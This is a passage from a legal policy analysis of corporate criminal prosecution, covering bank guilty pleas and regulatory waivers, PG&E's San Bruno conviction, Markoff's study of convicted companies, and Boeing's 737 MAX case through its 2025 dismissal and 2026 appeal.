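The FSA's warning was about the loss of HSBC's charter, and nobody revoked the charter of any bank in the table. The guilty pleas therefore don't establish that the British warnings were exaggerated, although BNP Paribas was also one of the world's largest banks and pleaded guilty to sanctions crimes involving billions of dollars. The pleas show that a large bank can survive a conviction when regulators have already removed the conviction's most dangerous effects, but they leave open what would happen to a bank that pleaded guilty without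 those assurances.

The agencies could probably have made similar arrangements for HSBC. In 2012 the OCC, the FSA and the prosecutors were already discussing the charter on the same calls, so they mainly needed a decision by the Comptroller.

### Whether such a conviction deters

A conviction may not deter banks if regulators remove its consequences. Werle, in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* (2019), illustrates the difficulty of deterring a bank with fines. He imagines a bank whose managers can earn $500 million from an illegal product and think there is a 10 percent chance that the government will catch and prosecute the bank. The fine would have to be $5 billion to cancel out the gain, because a tenth of $5 billion is $500 million.

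But the managers know that regulators believe a fine of $2 billion would endanger the financial system, and they conclude that the government will not go above that amount. The expected fine is a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million. That leaves an expected profit of $300 million, so the crime is worth committing unless the managers fear prison. With fines limited to $2 billion, the government would have to catch one in four such schemes to make them unprofitable.

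A guilty plea changes this calculation only if it adds a burden that a DPA would not. It may hurt a bank's reputation, and it puts the sentence before a judge. But if the waivers preserve the bank's business, its managers can treat the conviction as little more than a fine. The Republican staff quote the *Economist*, which reported that HSBC's shares rose on the day of its DPA because the deal ended the uncertainty over its American business. A plea with the waivers already in place removes much of the same uncertainty.

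Credit Suisse's later record supports the sceptics. In May 2025 one of its companies, by then owned by UBS, pleaded guilty to helping Americans hide more than $4 billion in offshore accounts and admitted that this had breached the 2014 plea agreement. The conviction and $2.6 billion payment in 2014 had not ended the conduct they punished, though one bank's relapse cannot show how many other crimes the pleas prevented.

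Some of the penalties went further than Werle's example suggests. BNP Paribas paid more than four times the limit in that example and survived, so the true limit for a strong bank may be much higher. New York's regulator also barred BNP Paribas from clearing some dollar payments for a year, and the OCC capped the size of TD Bank's American business, which restricts its growth as no single fine could. Regulators did not need a guilty plea to impose either restriction. Penalties that include a conviction can therefore deter a bank, but most of the deterrence probably comes from the other penalties.

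### Why so few individuals faced charges

The complaint that executives could use shareholders' money to avoid punishment still applied to both HSBC's DPA and the bank pleas. The House staff stress that prosecutors charged no HSBC executive or employee over the conduct in the DPA. Holder told Grassley that prosecuting the individuals responsible had "the greatest deterrent effect". Yet prosecutors charged individuals in only 34 percent of the 306 cases they settled with companies between 2001 and 2014, according to figures from Brandon Garrett that Werle cites.

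Werle blames the way prosecutors gather evidence. They rely heavily on the company to investigate itself, and its lawyers produce enough evidence for a settlement with the company but often not enough to convict a particular manager. Prosecutors can then announce a large payment without finding out who was responsible. Judges have almost no power to review a DPA, so nobody makes prosecutors keep investigating. Werle wants Congress to ban NPAs with companies and to let judges check, before a DPA takes effect, that prosecutors have collected enough evidence about individuals.

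He also argues that a company too big to jail has little reason to cooperate in good faith. Cooperation reduces a company's punishment, so a company that already expects a limited punishment has less to gain from it. A bank that did not fear indictment as KPMG did could investigate itself gently and avoid questions that led to its senior managers.

The Department of Justice tried to address the problem in September 2015, when Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates issued a memorandum on individual accountability. She told prosecutors to give a company no credit for cooperating unless it handed over all relevant facts about the people involved in the misconduct. Prosecutors also needed a clear plan for the cases against individuals before they settled with the company. The department relaxed the disclosure rule in 2018, asking only for the names of people who were substantially involved, and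 restored the stricter version in 2021.

The Yates memorandum gave companies a stronger reason to name employees involved in misconduct, but it left much of the investigating to the companies. If Werle is right, the rule works worst at the largest companies, where the threat behind it is least credible. He wants prosecutors to do more of the investigating themselves and to insist on a monitor at such companies.

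Better evidence would not guarantee convictions, however. In 2018 a New York jury acquitted three former traders from Citigroup, JPMorgan and Barclays of the currency conspiracy to which the banks had pleaded guilty in 2015. A bank may plead guilty even if prosecutors would struggle to prove the case to a jury, because a trial would be more dangerous than a fine. A person facing prison has much more reason to go to trial.

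## Pacific Gas and Electric and other companies that survived conviction

Regulators helped the banks that pleaded guilty after 2014 survive their convictions. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, fought its charges before a jury, as Andersen had, and lost. It stayed in business largely because its customers couldn't switch to another gas and electricity supplier.

### The San Bruno prosecution

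On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The blast killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes, according to the Associated Press report *PG&E found guilty of obstructing investigators* (Thanawala, 2016). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, blamed the company. It found more than 100 violations, some decades old, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

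A grand jury indicted PG&E in April 2014 for violating federal pipeline safety law, and a new indictment in July added a charge of obstructing the NTSB. The trial jury eventually had to decide twelve counts, eleven on safety and one on obstruction. On August 9, 2016, after a five-and-a-half-week trial, it convicted PG&E of obstruction and five of the safety counts and acquitted the company of the other six. The jurors had deliberated for seven days, according to ABC News' *California Utility Guilty Of Obstructing Investigators* (2016).

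The safety charges against PG&E concerned how it had kept records and assessed risks between 2007 and 2010. None of the counts accused it of causing the deaths. According to the evidence prosecutors set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*, the company knew that its records on larger pipelines were inaccurate or incomplete and chose not to correct them. It also failed to prioritize pipelines that had carried gas at too high a pressure. PG&E replied that its employees had done their best with ambiguous regulations, an argument that may have helped it on the six counts it won.

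The obstruction count concerned a letter PG&E wrote to withdraw a document it had given the NTSB during the investigation. The document was a version of PG&E's policy on pipelines with possible manufacturing defects. Under this policy, PG&E did not treat many of its oldest pipelines as high-risk, although they ran through residential areas. PG&E called the document an unapproved draft sent by mistake, but according to prosecutors, the company had followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011.

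PG&E's conviction comes closest, of those described so far, to punishing a false report, because the company misled a safety agency about how it managed a danger. Andersen's winning argument would have helped PG&E less. Prosecutors charged the utility under section 1505, which covers obstruction of federal agencies. In 1996 Congress had defined "corruptly" in that section as acting with an improper purpose, expressly including making a false or misleading statement.

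Prosecutors had originally sought a fine of $562 million, twice the $281 million they said PG&E had gained from its crimes. They would have had to prove that gain to the jury beyond a reasonable doubt, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Southern Union Company v. United States* in 2012 that a jury must find any fact that raises a criminal fine above its normal maximum. On August 2, a week before the verdict, prosecutors unexpectedly dropped the larger fine. That simplified their case but reduced the most PG&E could pay to $3 million.

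Judge Thelton Henderson imposed the maximum sentence in January 2017, a fine of $500,000 for each of the six counts and five years' probation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* lists the other terms. A monitor would approve PG&E's new compliance programme and inspect its records. PG&E had to perform 10,000 hours of community service, 2,000 of them by high-level employees. It also had to spend up to $3 million publicising its crimes, with full-page notices in two newspapers and television commercials. As far as possible, the commercials had to run on the same channels and at the same times as those PG&E had broadcast around the trial.

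An FBI official said the sentence showed that no company was too large to be held accountable. The conviction supports that claim better than the $3 million fine does, since PG&E's revenue in 2016 was more than $17 billion, or about $3 million every hour and a half. In 2015, California's utility regulator had imposed penalties of $1.6 billion over the San Bruno explosion, more than 500 times the criminal fine.

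### Why PG&E survived, and why it later went bankrupt

PG&E's formal sentence was heavier than Andersen's. Both faced a normal maximum of $500,000 a count and five years' probation, but Andersen had one count and PG&E had six. The collateral consequences were worse for Andersen. An SEC rule automatically took away its right to audit after a felony conviction, and no similar rule applied to PG&E's right to supply gas. A family in San Bruno that no longer trusted PG&E could complain to the state, but it could not connect its stove to another company's pipes. California could not easily close the company either, because millions of people would still have needed heat and light.

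PG&E went bankrupt in January 2019, two years after the sentence, because of wildfires rather than its conviction. Its power lines had started several large fires in northern California in 2017, and in November 2018 one of them started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company estimated that it might owe more than $30 billion, 10,000 times the San Bruno fine. California law increased this potential liability because it can make a utility pay for property damage caused by its equipment even if the utility was not negligent.

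In June 2020, while still in bankruptcy, PG&E pleaded guilty in state court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The fine was again only a few million dollars. PG&E left bankruptcy about two weeks later, after agreeing to pay the fire victims and other claimants about $25 billion. The bankruptcy shows that civil claims can overwhelm even a monopoly, but it is not evidence for the Andersen effect, the claim that indicting or convicting a large company is likely to destroy it.

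The case offers less support for the idea that conviction reforms a company. PG&E was on probation for the San Bruno crimes when the Camp Fire started. William Alsup, the judge who took over the case, added probation conditions about clearing trees near power lines. When the probation ended in January 2022, he concluded that it had failed to rehabilitate the company.

### Markoff's study of convicted companies

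PG&E is an unusual company, so its survival is weak evidence of how most businesses would fare after a conviction. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) tried to answer that wider question by tracing what happened to convicted companies. He wrote that nobody had studied the question empirically before, although a decade of policy had depended on the answer.

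Markoff used a database of convicted organisations compiled by Brandon Garrett and picked out the publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the counts from a draft he was sending to law reviews:

| What became of the company | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in business, on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name | 36 |
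| Merged or sold on favourable terms | 11 |
| Failed | 4 |
| Total | 51 |

Markoff counted a company as a failure if its fate "could reasonably be described" as one. He treated a merger or sale as harmless if the circumstances were favourable and did not suggest that the business had failed. He found four failures but decided that a conviction could not reasonably explain any of them, and concluded that no public company had failed because of a conviction in those ten years.

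These definitions are sensible, but applying them requires judgement. A company can fail for several reasons, as Andersen did, and a conviction may close a business already weakened by debt or lawsuits. If a reader disagreed with Markoff about just one of the four, the rate of failure caused by conviction would rise from zero to about 2 percent. A favourable sale can also hide some damage, because owners may sell sooner, or for less, after a conviction.

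The sample is also small. If each convicted company had a 2 percent risk of being destroyed by its conviction, a study of 51 such companies would still find no failures about 36 percent of the time. The data therefore rule out that conviction usually destroys a public company, but they don't rule out a 2 percent risk. A prosecutor might accept that risk for a maker of car parts but worry about it for one of four large auditors.

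Markoff argued that prosecutors should seek far more guilty pleas and keep DPAs for exceptional cases. He found that many of the plea agreements required compliance programmes, the kind of reform usually cited in defence of DPAs. Under his proposed "core business model", prosecutors would ask whether a conviction would threaten the company's main business, and could still offer a DPA if it would. Defence lawyers could use the same test to decide which crimes a client could safely admit. He thought a client would sometimes do better to plead guilty, or even to go to trial if the evidence was weak, than to accept a DPA with intrusive reforms.

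Several large companies have survived guilty pleas. BP pleaded guilty after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. It pleaded guilty again after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, to crimes that included eleven counts of manslaughter, and paid a fine of $1.256 billion. Siemens, the German engineering group, pleaded guilty over a worldwide bribery scheme and later gained a reputation as a model of compliance. *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?*, McAdams's review of Garrett's book on corporate prosecution, describes both companies' cases. Volkswagen also survived its 2017 guilty plea over emissions fraud.

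### How prosecutors' choices affect the count

The main difficulty with Markoff's finding is that prosecutors did not choose the 51 companies at random. In its guidance, the Department of Justice told them to consider collateral consequences, so the companies most likely to collapse should have been the most likely to receive a DPA.

Suppose, for example, that 100 large companies have committed crimes and 20 of them would collapse if convicted. Prosecutors correctly identify those 20, give them all DPAs, and convict 40 of the other 80. A researcher who studies the 40 convictions will find no failures, even though one in five of the original companies would not have survived a conviction.

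There is good evidence that prosecutors sorted companies this way at least some of the time. KPMG and HSBC both received DPAs after warnings that a charge or conviction would be disastrous. Werle observes that when the government succeeds in a case against a company whose failure it could not tolerate, the case usually ends in a DPA. *Does Conviction Matter?*, a draft paper by Alexander and Arlen, also includes collateral consequences among the possible influences on prosecutors' decisions.

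Baker (2019), in *Prosecuting in the Shadows*, agrees with Markoff that fear of collateral consequences has made prosecutors too cautious. He also writes that nearly every large corporation facing prosecution has taken a DPA or an NPA, which he uses to rebut officials who said a DPA punishes as severely as a guilty plea. If he were right, the convicted companies would be a small and unusual group, which would make the selection problem worse. But Markoff's 51 public companies, and the banks convicted since, suggest that "nearly every" goes too far. Companies' preference for DPAs also shows only that they expect a conviction to hurt them more, and is little evidence of whether it would ruin them.

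Selection can also occur in the plea itself, because prosecutors can choose which company to convict and of which offence, as they did with the banks. The Siemens parent company pleaded guilty to accounting offences rather than bribery, at a time when European rules excluded companies convicted of corruption from public contracts. Such a case appears in a database as a conviction, even though the plea avoided one of the most dangerous possible consequences.

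Markoff studied convictions, so his data may also miss companies that collapsed between indictment and verdict. Andersen lost much of its business in that period. His study is therefore better evidence about guilty pleas, which companies negotiate in advance, than about contested indictments like Andersen's.

Andersen falls outside the sample because it was a private partnership. So do the four large auditors that remain. A partnership may also be easier to destroy than a public company, because partners who lose confidence in an accounting firm can leave and take their clients and staff with them. An oil company still has its wells after shareholders lose confidence and sell their shares.

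Markoff's defenders have some answers to the selection problem. In UVA Law's *Faculty Q&A*, an interview about his research, Garrett says foreign firms routinely had to plead guilty while others received DPAs and NPAs. According to McAdams, foreign companies account for 13 percent of the corporate plea agreements in Garrett's data. If prosecutors treated these companies more harshly for reasons unrelated to their strength, they offer a fairer test of whether conviction is fatal, and it was "plainly not always" fatal to them. But many of them do most of their business outside the United States, where an American conviction or debarment may do less harm, so their survival is an imperfect guide to what would happen to an American contractor.

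It is also uncertain how well prosecutors can tell which companies are fragile. McAdams reports that Garrett called their choice between a DPA and a plea largely a "black box". If prosecutors often misjudge fragility, or decide for other reasons, some fragile companies should have been convicted, and Markoff should have found failures. He found none, which is modest evidence in his favour. The bank pleas after 2014 add a little more, since some came from institutions that officials would once have hesitated to convict, though those banks had waivers.

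Later research has compared pleas and DPAs more carefully, but to study a different outcome. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, measured later misconduct at public companies that settled federal prosecutions between 2003 and 2018, comparing changes over time in one group with changes in another. She only cited Markoff on survival. Correcting Markoff's result for selection would require similar companies that were treated differently for an accidental reason, such as which prosecutor's office handled the case.

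A conviction can also do lasting damage to a company that survives it. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *SUNY Canton Professors Say Corporate Crime Hurts Investors*, researchers at SUNY Canton studied 127 large global businesses between 2001 and 2010 and found that corporate crime reduced their long-term value, especially after a conviction in the United States. Alexander and Arlen doubt that the conviction itself adds to the loss of reputation. They argue that a plea and a DPA can reveal the same facts and require the same reforms, so customers and lenders learn nothing more from a guilty plea. Both claims can be true if prosecutors tend to convict companies whose crimes were worse to begin with.

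Even with these weaknesses, the study suggests that a company's lawyers should bear the burden of showing that a conviction would be fatal. They cannot simply cite Andersen, but need to explain what would make their client more like Andersen than like the other 51.

### What makes a company fragile

Andersen's most obvious weakness was that a conviction would end its right to audit public companies. *Indicting Corporations Revisited*, a law journal article, says this loss "amounted to death" for such a firm. Losing a licence has this effect only if the company cannot do its main business without it. After BP's second guilty plea, the government barred it from new federal contracts for more than a year, until March 2014. BP lost a valuable customer but could still sell oil to other customers.

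Andersen's clients were also free to leave, and the risk that the firm would be convicted partway through an audit gave them a reason to leave early. Each client that left reduced the money Andersen had to keep its remaining staff, which made further departures more likely. PG&E's customers had at least as much reason to be angry, but their anger could not reduce the company's sales.

Andersen's last weakness was the kind of service it sold. Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors who tried the case, wrote in a 2016 book that the large auditors were "exceptionally at risk" because their core service depended on a reputation for honesty. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes him at length. An auditor's signature is valuable because investors believe it. Even a client that trusted its own Andersen team might have needed to leave, because the investors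 who read its accounts no longer trusted Andersen. By contrast, a driver who thinks badly of BP can see that its petrol works as well as before.

| Company | Would a conviction remove a vital licence? | Could customers leave? | Did the product depend on trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen | Yes, unless the SEC granted a waiver | Yes | Almost entirely |
| PG&E | Not automatically | Hardly at all | Much less |
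| BP | No, although it lost new federal contracts for a time | Yes | Only slightly |
| Large banks | Possibly, but regulators left their charters in place | Yes | To a large extent |

The banks survived even though they shared two of Andersen's weaknesses. Their depositors could leave, and they depended on confidence, but regulators had protected their licences. This suggests that the weaknesses are most dangerous in combination. A client might wait for the end of the trial if it were sure its auditor would keep its licence, but otherwise it would have to plan for a conviction.

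SAC Capital, a large American hedge fund, fared worse than the banks but better than Andersen. *The "Too Big to Jail" Effect* (Golumbic and Lichy, 2014) cites its guilty plea, along with those of other financial firms, as evidence of a tougher approach. Like Andersen, SAC was privately owned, and its clients could withdraw. After agreeing in 2013 to plead guilty to insider trading, it stopped managing money for outside investors. It survived under a new name because its founder, Steven Cohen, had billions of dollars of his own for it to invest.

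Of the consequences of a conviction, the government has the most control over whether the company keeps its licence, as the bank waivers showed, unless a rule makes exclusion automatic. The published version of *Does Conviction Matter?* argues that agencies may be better able to protect their interests after a DPA than after a guilty plea, because a DPA often lets them exclude a company only when that is appropriate.

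Baker would go further and have an agency with economists, such as the Federal Reserve or the SEC, judge the collateral consequences instead of prosecutors. The agency would publish a written assessment for others to criticise, so it would at least have to say which licence, customers or markets were at risk. Expertise alone might not be enough, since the Treasury could not offer a meaningful assessment in HSBC's case. But a published estimate would be harder to inflate than a warning from the company's own lawyers.

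The loss of reputation is much harder to manage. Buell thinks prosecutors cannot control it once a case becomes public, but he does not consider this a reason to avoid charging companies. He thinks prosecutors should first seek an orderly settlement that limits the harm. If the company refuses, he thinks they must go ahead despite the consequences, because otherwise no company would face a credible risk of criminal liability.

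## Boeing, 2021 to 2026: deceiving the aviation regulator

Boeing's case tested whether that risk was credible for a company the government itself depends on. Boeing and its European rival Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, and Boeing also builds fighters, tankers and satellites for the American armed forces. In January 2021 Boeing admitted deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, about software on its 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Among the large corporate prosecutions since Andersen, this is probably the closest precedent for a false report by a frontier AI developer, because the crime was misleading a regulator about how a product worked. The case lasted almost five years and ended without a conviction.

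### What Boeing admitted

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, to save fuel. In one extreme manoeuvre, a tight corkscrew turn at high speed, the engines made the nose pitch up. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. One group at the FAA decided whether the plane was airworthy, and another decided how much extra training to require of pilots who already flew the older 737. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees, and both groups relied on Boeing to tell them what had changed.

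The training decision was worth a great deal of money. Pilots could complete "Level B" training on a tablet in a few hours, but "Level D" generally meant sessions in a full-flight simulator, a machine that costs millions of dollars. Airlines would have had less reason to choose the 737 MAX over a rival's plane if their pilots had needed simulator training. Boeing therefore stated that it aimed to design the plane so that pilots would need no training above Level B.

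In June 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could operate only in the high-speed turn. That was true at the time, but Boeing later extended the software to nearly the plane's whole speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally approved Level B in August 2016. That November the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

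The crime began when the two pilots kept quiet. According to the facts Boeing accepted in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, they did so because the truth might have threatened the Level B approval. The chief pilot twice asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report on the plane. The report, which the FAA published in July 2017, did not mention the software, and neither did the manuals for airline pilots. A company can therefore commit fraud by failing to correct a statement it made in good faith.

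A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights. According to Fortune (2024), the Lion Air pilots did not know about the software, while the Ethiopian crew knew about it but could not regain control. After the first crash, the chief pilot's former colleague misled the FAA again by claiming he had not known about MCAS's wider range. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

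### A small fine in a large settlement

On January 7, 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the case for three years. They put the total cost to Boeing at just over $2.5 billion:

| Part of the settlement | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10% |
| Compensation to airlines for the grounding | $1,770 million | 70% |
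| Fund for the families of the dead | $500 million | 20% |

The penalty equalled what Boeing thought it had saved by avoiding simulator training. It was also the lowest fine in the sentencing guidelines' range, which went up to $487.2 million. As Werle's bank example showed, a fine that only matches the gain is too small to deter a company that might escape detection.

The compensation for airlines was seven times as large as the penalty, but Boeing could subtract what it had already paid them. Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski reported in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* that Boeing took a new charge of only $743.6 million in its accounts, which equals the penalty plus the families' fund.

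Boeing's record weighed against leniency. It had not reported its own misconduct, and its response had frustrated the investigation for six months. It had also been convicted in 1989 of illegally obtaining confidential military planning documents, and had signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2006 over procurement fraud. In its favour, it had later identified important documents and witnesses, changed its top leadership and reorganised its engineers. Prosecutors did not require a monitor, partly because they thought the misconduct had involved few employees and no senior managers, and partly because others at Boeing had told the airworthiness group the truth.

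The only person they charged was Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

### Whether the families counted as victims

Prosecutors negotiated the agreement without consulting the families. In February 2020 a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families had contacted the Department of Justice, which replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologised and blamed an internal miscommunication. The Crime Victims' Rights Act entitles victims to confer with prosecutors and to receive timely notice of a DPA, but prosecutors believed that the Act did not apply because the passengers were not victims of the crime, which was deceiving the FAA.

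Judge Reed O'Connor, who had the case in Fort Worth, disagreed. In October 2022 he ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" the families, according to the Justice Department's history of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The ruling was the families' most important victory because, under its reasoning, people hurt by a product can also be victims of the lie its maker told the regulator, which gives them a right to address the criminal court. At its arraignment in January 2023, Boeing pleaded not guilty, although it had accepted the facts of the crime two years earlier.

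The ruling gave the families little power over the result. In February 2023 O'Connor found that prosecutors had violated the Act through a legal error, not in bad faith, but held that he could not rewrite the agreement. The Fifth Circuit ruled in December 2023 that the families' appeal was premature. If prosecutors later asked to dismiss the charge, O'Connor would have to consider the public interest and the families' rights.

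### The door plug and the breach

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Until the accident, Boeing had seemed likely to escape the charge for good (Fortune, 2024). Prosecutors had six months after the term ended to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises, and on May 14 they told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement.

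Prosecutors based the breach on a complaint that Boeing's programme for preventing fraud did not properly cover its factories, rather than on a new crime. Boeing has to certify to the FAA that each new plane matches its approved design, and the employee who signs relies on the factory's records. Prosecutors later set out their findings in an attachment to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own assessments had warned that performing assembly steps out of order could produce an unairworthy plane. Senior executives gave higher priority to keeping planes moving through the factory, and the compliance department took no part in the assessments.

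The accident showed why factory records matter. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing, and Boeing had no record of workers removing the panel. The families' lawyers said that the accident had forced the government to find a breach. The timing supports their claim, since prosecutors had received regular compliance reports from Boeing for three years without declaring a breach.

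As in most such agreements, prosecutors alone decided whether Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing could not dispute at trial the facts it had agreed to. It had only 30 days to reply in writing. Prosecutors could then extend the agreement by up to a year or revive the charge, because the statute of limitations had been suspended.

### The guilty plea that a judge rejected

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2024), the fine would be the legal maximum of $487.2 million, with credit for the $243.6 million Boeing had paid in 2021. The judge would decide how much restitution Boeing owed the families. Boeing would also serve three years' probation under a monitor and spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety.

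Many of the families wanted a trial. Some calculated that the sentencing guidelines supported a fine of up to $42.6 billion, even before any increase for the deaths. The government put the maximum at twice the amount Boeing had agreed it saved. To seek a far larger fine, prosecutors would have had to prove a much larger gain or loss to a jury, which they had chosen to avoid in the PG&E case.

The families also objected to the terms on the monitor. Prosecutors would choose the monitor, who would report to them, and Boeing could reject one of their six candidates. O'Connor could not require Boeing, as a condition of probation, to follow the monitor's advice on preventing fraud. The families wanted the court to take over from prosecutors, who they said had already supervised Boeing for three years and failed. Prosecutors answered that they had long experience with monitors. Boeing asked that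 the monitor deal only with fraud and not interfere with the FAA.

O'Connor rejected the plea deal on December 5, 2024. He agreed with the families that its terms wrongly limited the court's role, but his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024) devoted far more space to a clause under which prosecutors would choose the monitor in keeping with the department's "commitment to diversity and inclusion". Prosecutors assured him that they would choose on merit alone, but he was not convinced. Todd Haugh, an expert on business law, could not recall any earlier corporate plea deal that had failed on this ground, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*.

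In his order, O'Connor left room for another plea and did not find the fine too low. Prosecutors and Boeing could have met both of his objections by deleting the diversity clause and giving him a role in choosing and supervising the monitor. Instead, under the administration that took office in January 2025, prosecutors negotiated a deal with no guilty plea and no monitor. O'Connor had no power to make them seek a stricter plea.

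### The non-prosecution agreement and the dismissal

Judge O'Connor had scheduled a trial for June 2025. On May 29, prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement, and prosecutors asked him to dismiss the charge.

| | Proposed plea, July 2024 | NPA, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | One felony | None |
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| New payment to families | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million |
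| Spending on compliance and safety | At least $455 million | At least $455 million, counted from July 2024 |
| Outside supervision | Monitor chosen by prosecutors, for three years | Consultant chosen by Boeing, for two years |

Boeing paid the same new fine that the plea would have required but avoided the conviction. The Department of Justice said the company would "pay and invest" more than $1.1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Two-fifths of this was for Boeing's own compliance and safety programmes. The families gained a fixed sum, about $1.3 million for each person killed, in addition to the 2021 fund.

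Prosecutors said they made the change because Boeing had greatly improved its controls since the plea deal and the FAA was watching it more closely. Fortune (2025) reported that they also thought a trial was risky, because a jury had acquitted Forkner and Boeing might dispute whether it had broken the 2021 agreement.

Families who opposed the deal replied that the risk was imaginary and that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction. They also feared that the legal deadline for the charge had passed, so prosecutors could not bring it again if Boeing broke its new promises. Other families supported the agreement. Lawyers for more than 60 of them told the court that prosecutors had consulted them reasonably.

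O'Connor agreed with much of the criticism. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the claim of trial risk "unserious" because prosecutors already had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and its chief legal officer. The 2021 agreement had also let prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing had breached it. He pointed out that the government had wanted an independent monitor in 2024 because it thought Boeing could not reform itself, but now trusted Boeing to pick its own consultant. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

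O'Connor's answer about Forkner was less convincing. Forkner had argued that Boeing made him a scapegoat for company-wide failures, and O'Connor thought this defence was consistent with the case against Boeing, which he read as an attack on its corporate culture. But the statement of facts Boeing signed describes a conspiracy between two pilots, and prosecutors had said in 2021 that the misconduct was not widespread. A jury that doubted Forkner's intent to deceive might have doubted Boeing's too. Boeing's confession was still strong evidence against it, because the company had agreed that those facts proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt.

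On November 6, 2025, O'Connor nevertheless dismissed the case. Precedent required him to presume that prosecutors were acting in good faith and barred him from substituting his own view of the public interest for theirs. He also refused the families' request for a special prosecutor. Denying the dismissal might have achieved little, because prosecutors and Boeing had agreed that the NPA would bind them either way. The charge would have remained, but nobody would have been willing to prosecute it.

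### The families' appeal in 2026

Some of the families went back to the Fifth Circuit. Boeing's lawyers there included Mark Filip and Paul Clement, both former government officials. Filip had signed the 2008 guidance on charging companies, and Clement had opposed Andersen's appeal to the Supreme Court. At the hearing in February, Clement said that more than 60 families had "affirmatively supported" the deal and that dozens more had not opposed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

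On March 31, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel ruled against the families in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, meaning a ruling on it would have no practical effect, because Boeing's breach had released the government from its obligations under the agreement. They also found that a video call with the families in May 2025 had satisfied the duty to confer about the NPA. But they eased the families' fear about the deadline by ruling that prosecutors could charge Boeing again if it broke the NPA, because the original charge was still pending when the two sides signed. The judges said they had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest.

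Paul Cassell, a law professor who represents the families, protested in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. His complaint is fair, because O'Connor had found that prosecutors broke the law when they left the families out, yet no court provided a remedy, and Boeing's own breach ended the claim.

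The families asked all the judges of the Fifth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling let corporate defendants exploit a "mootness" loophole, as Chiem (2026) reported in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*. The court refused on May 22, and its decision took effect on June 18. The Justice Department's history of the case, updated on July 24, listed no appeal to the Supreme Court.

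### Defence contracts, jobs and debarment

Prosecutors did not list defence contracts, jobs or the lack of another supplier among their reasons in either the 2021 agreement or the 2025 one, and O'Connor recorded no such argument from them when he dismissed the charge. In the KPMG and HSBC cases, by contrast, Gonzales and Holder spoke publicly about harm to the economy. Boeing's importance to the country may still explain its treatment. Contracts with the US government brought in more than a third of its revenue in 2023, and some of its military aircraft have no quick substitute.

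Prosecutors may still have considered Boeing's importance in private. The warnings about HSBC's charter became public only because congressional staff obtained Treasury e-mails, and no similar records about Boeing have come out. But the government's dependence on Boeing cannot alone explain why the 2024 guilty plea gave way to the 2025 NPA. The armed forces needed Boeing as much in 2024 as in 2025, and prosecutors were ready to convict it in 2024. The judge's rejection of the plea and the change of administration better explain the timing. Dependence could have played a larger part in 2021, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

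Debarment was legally possible throughout, because the agreements did not bind the Pentagon and federal purchasing rules let an agency exclude a contractor for serious misconduct even without a conviction. The plea would have made debarment a more pressing issue. Legal Dive reported in July 2024 that a convicted Boeing would probably need waivers to keep working for the Department of Defense and other agencies.

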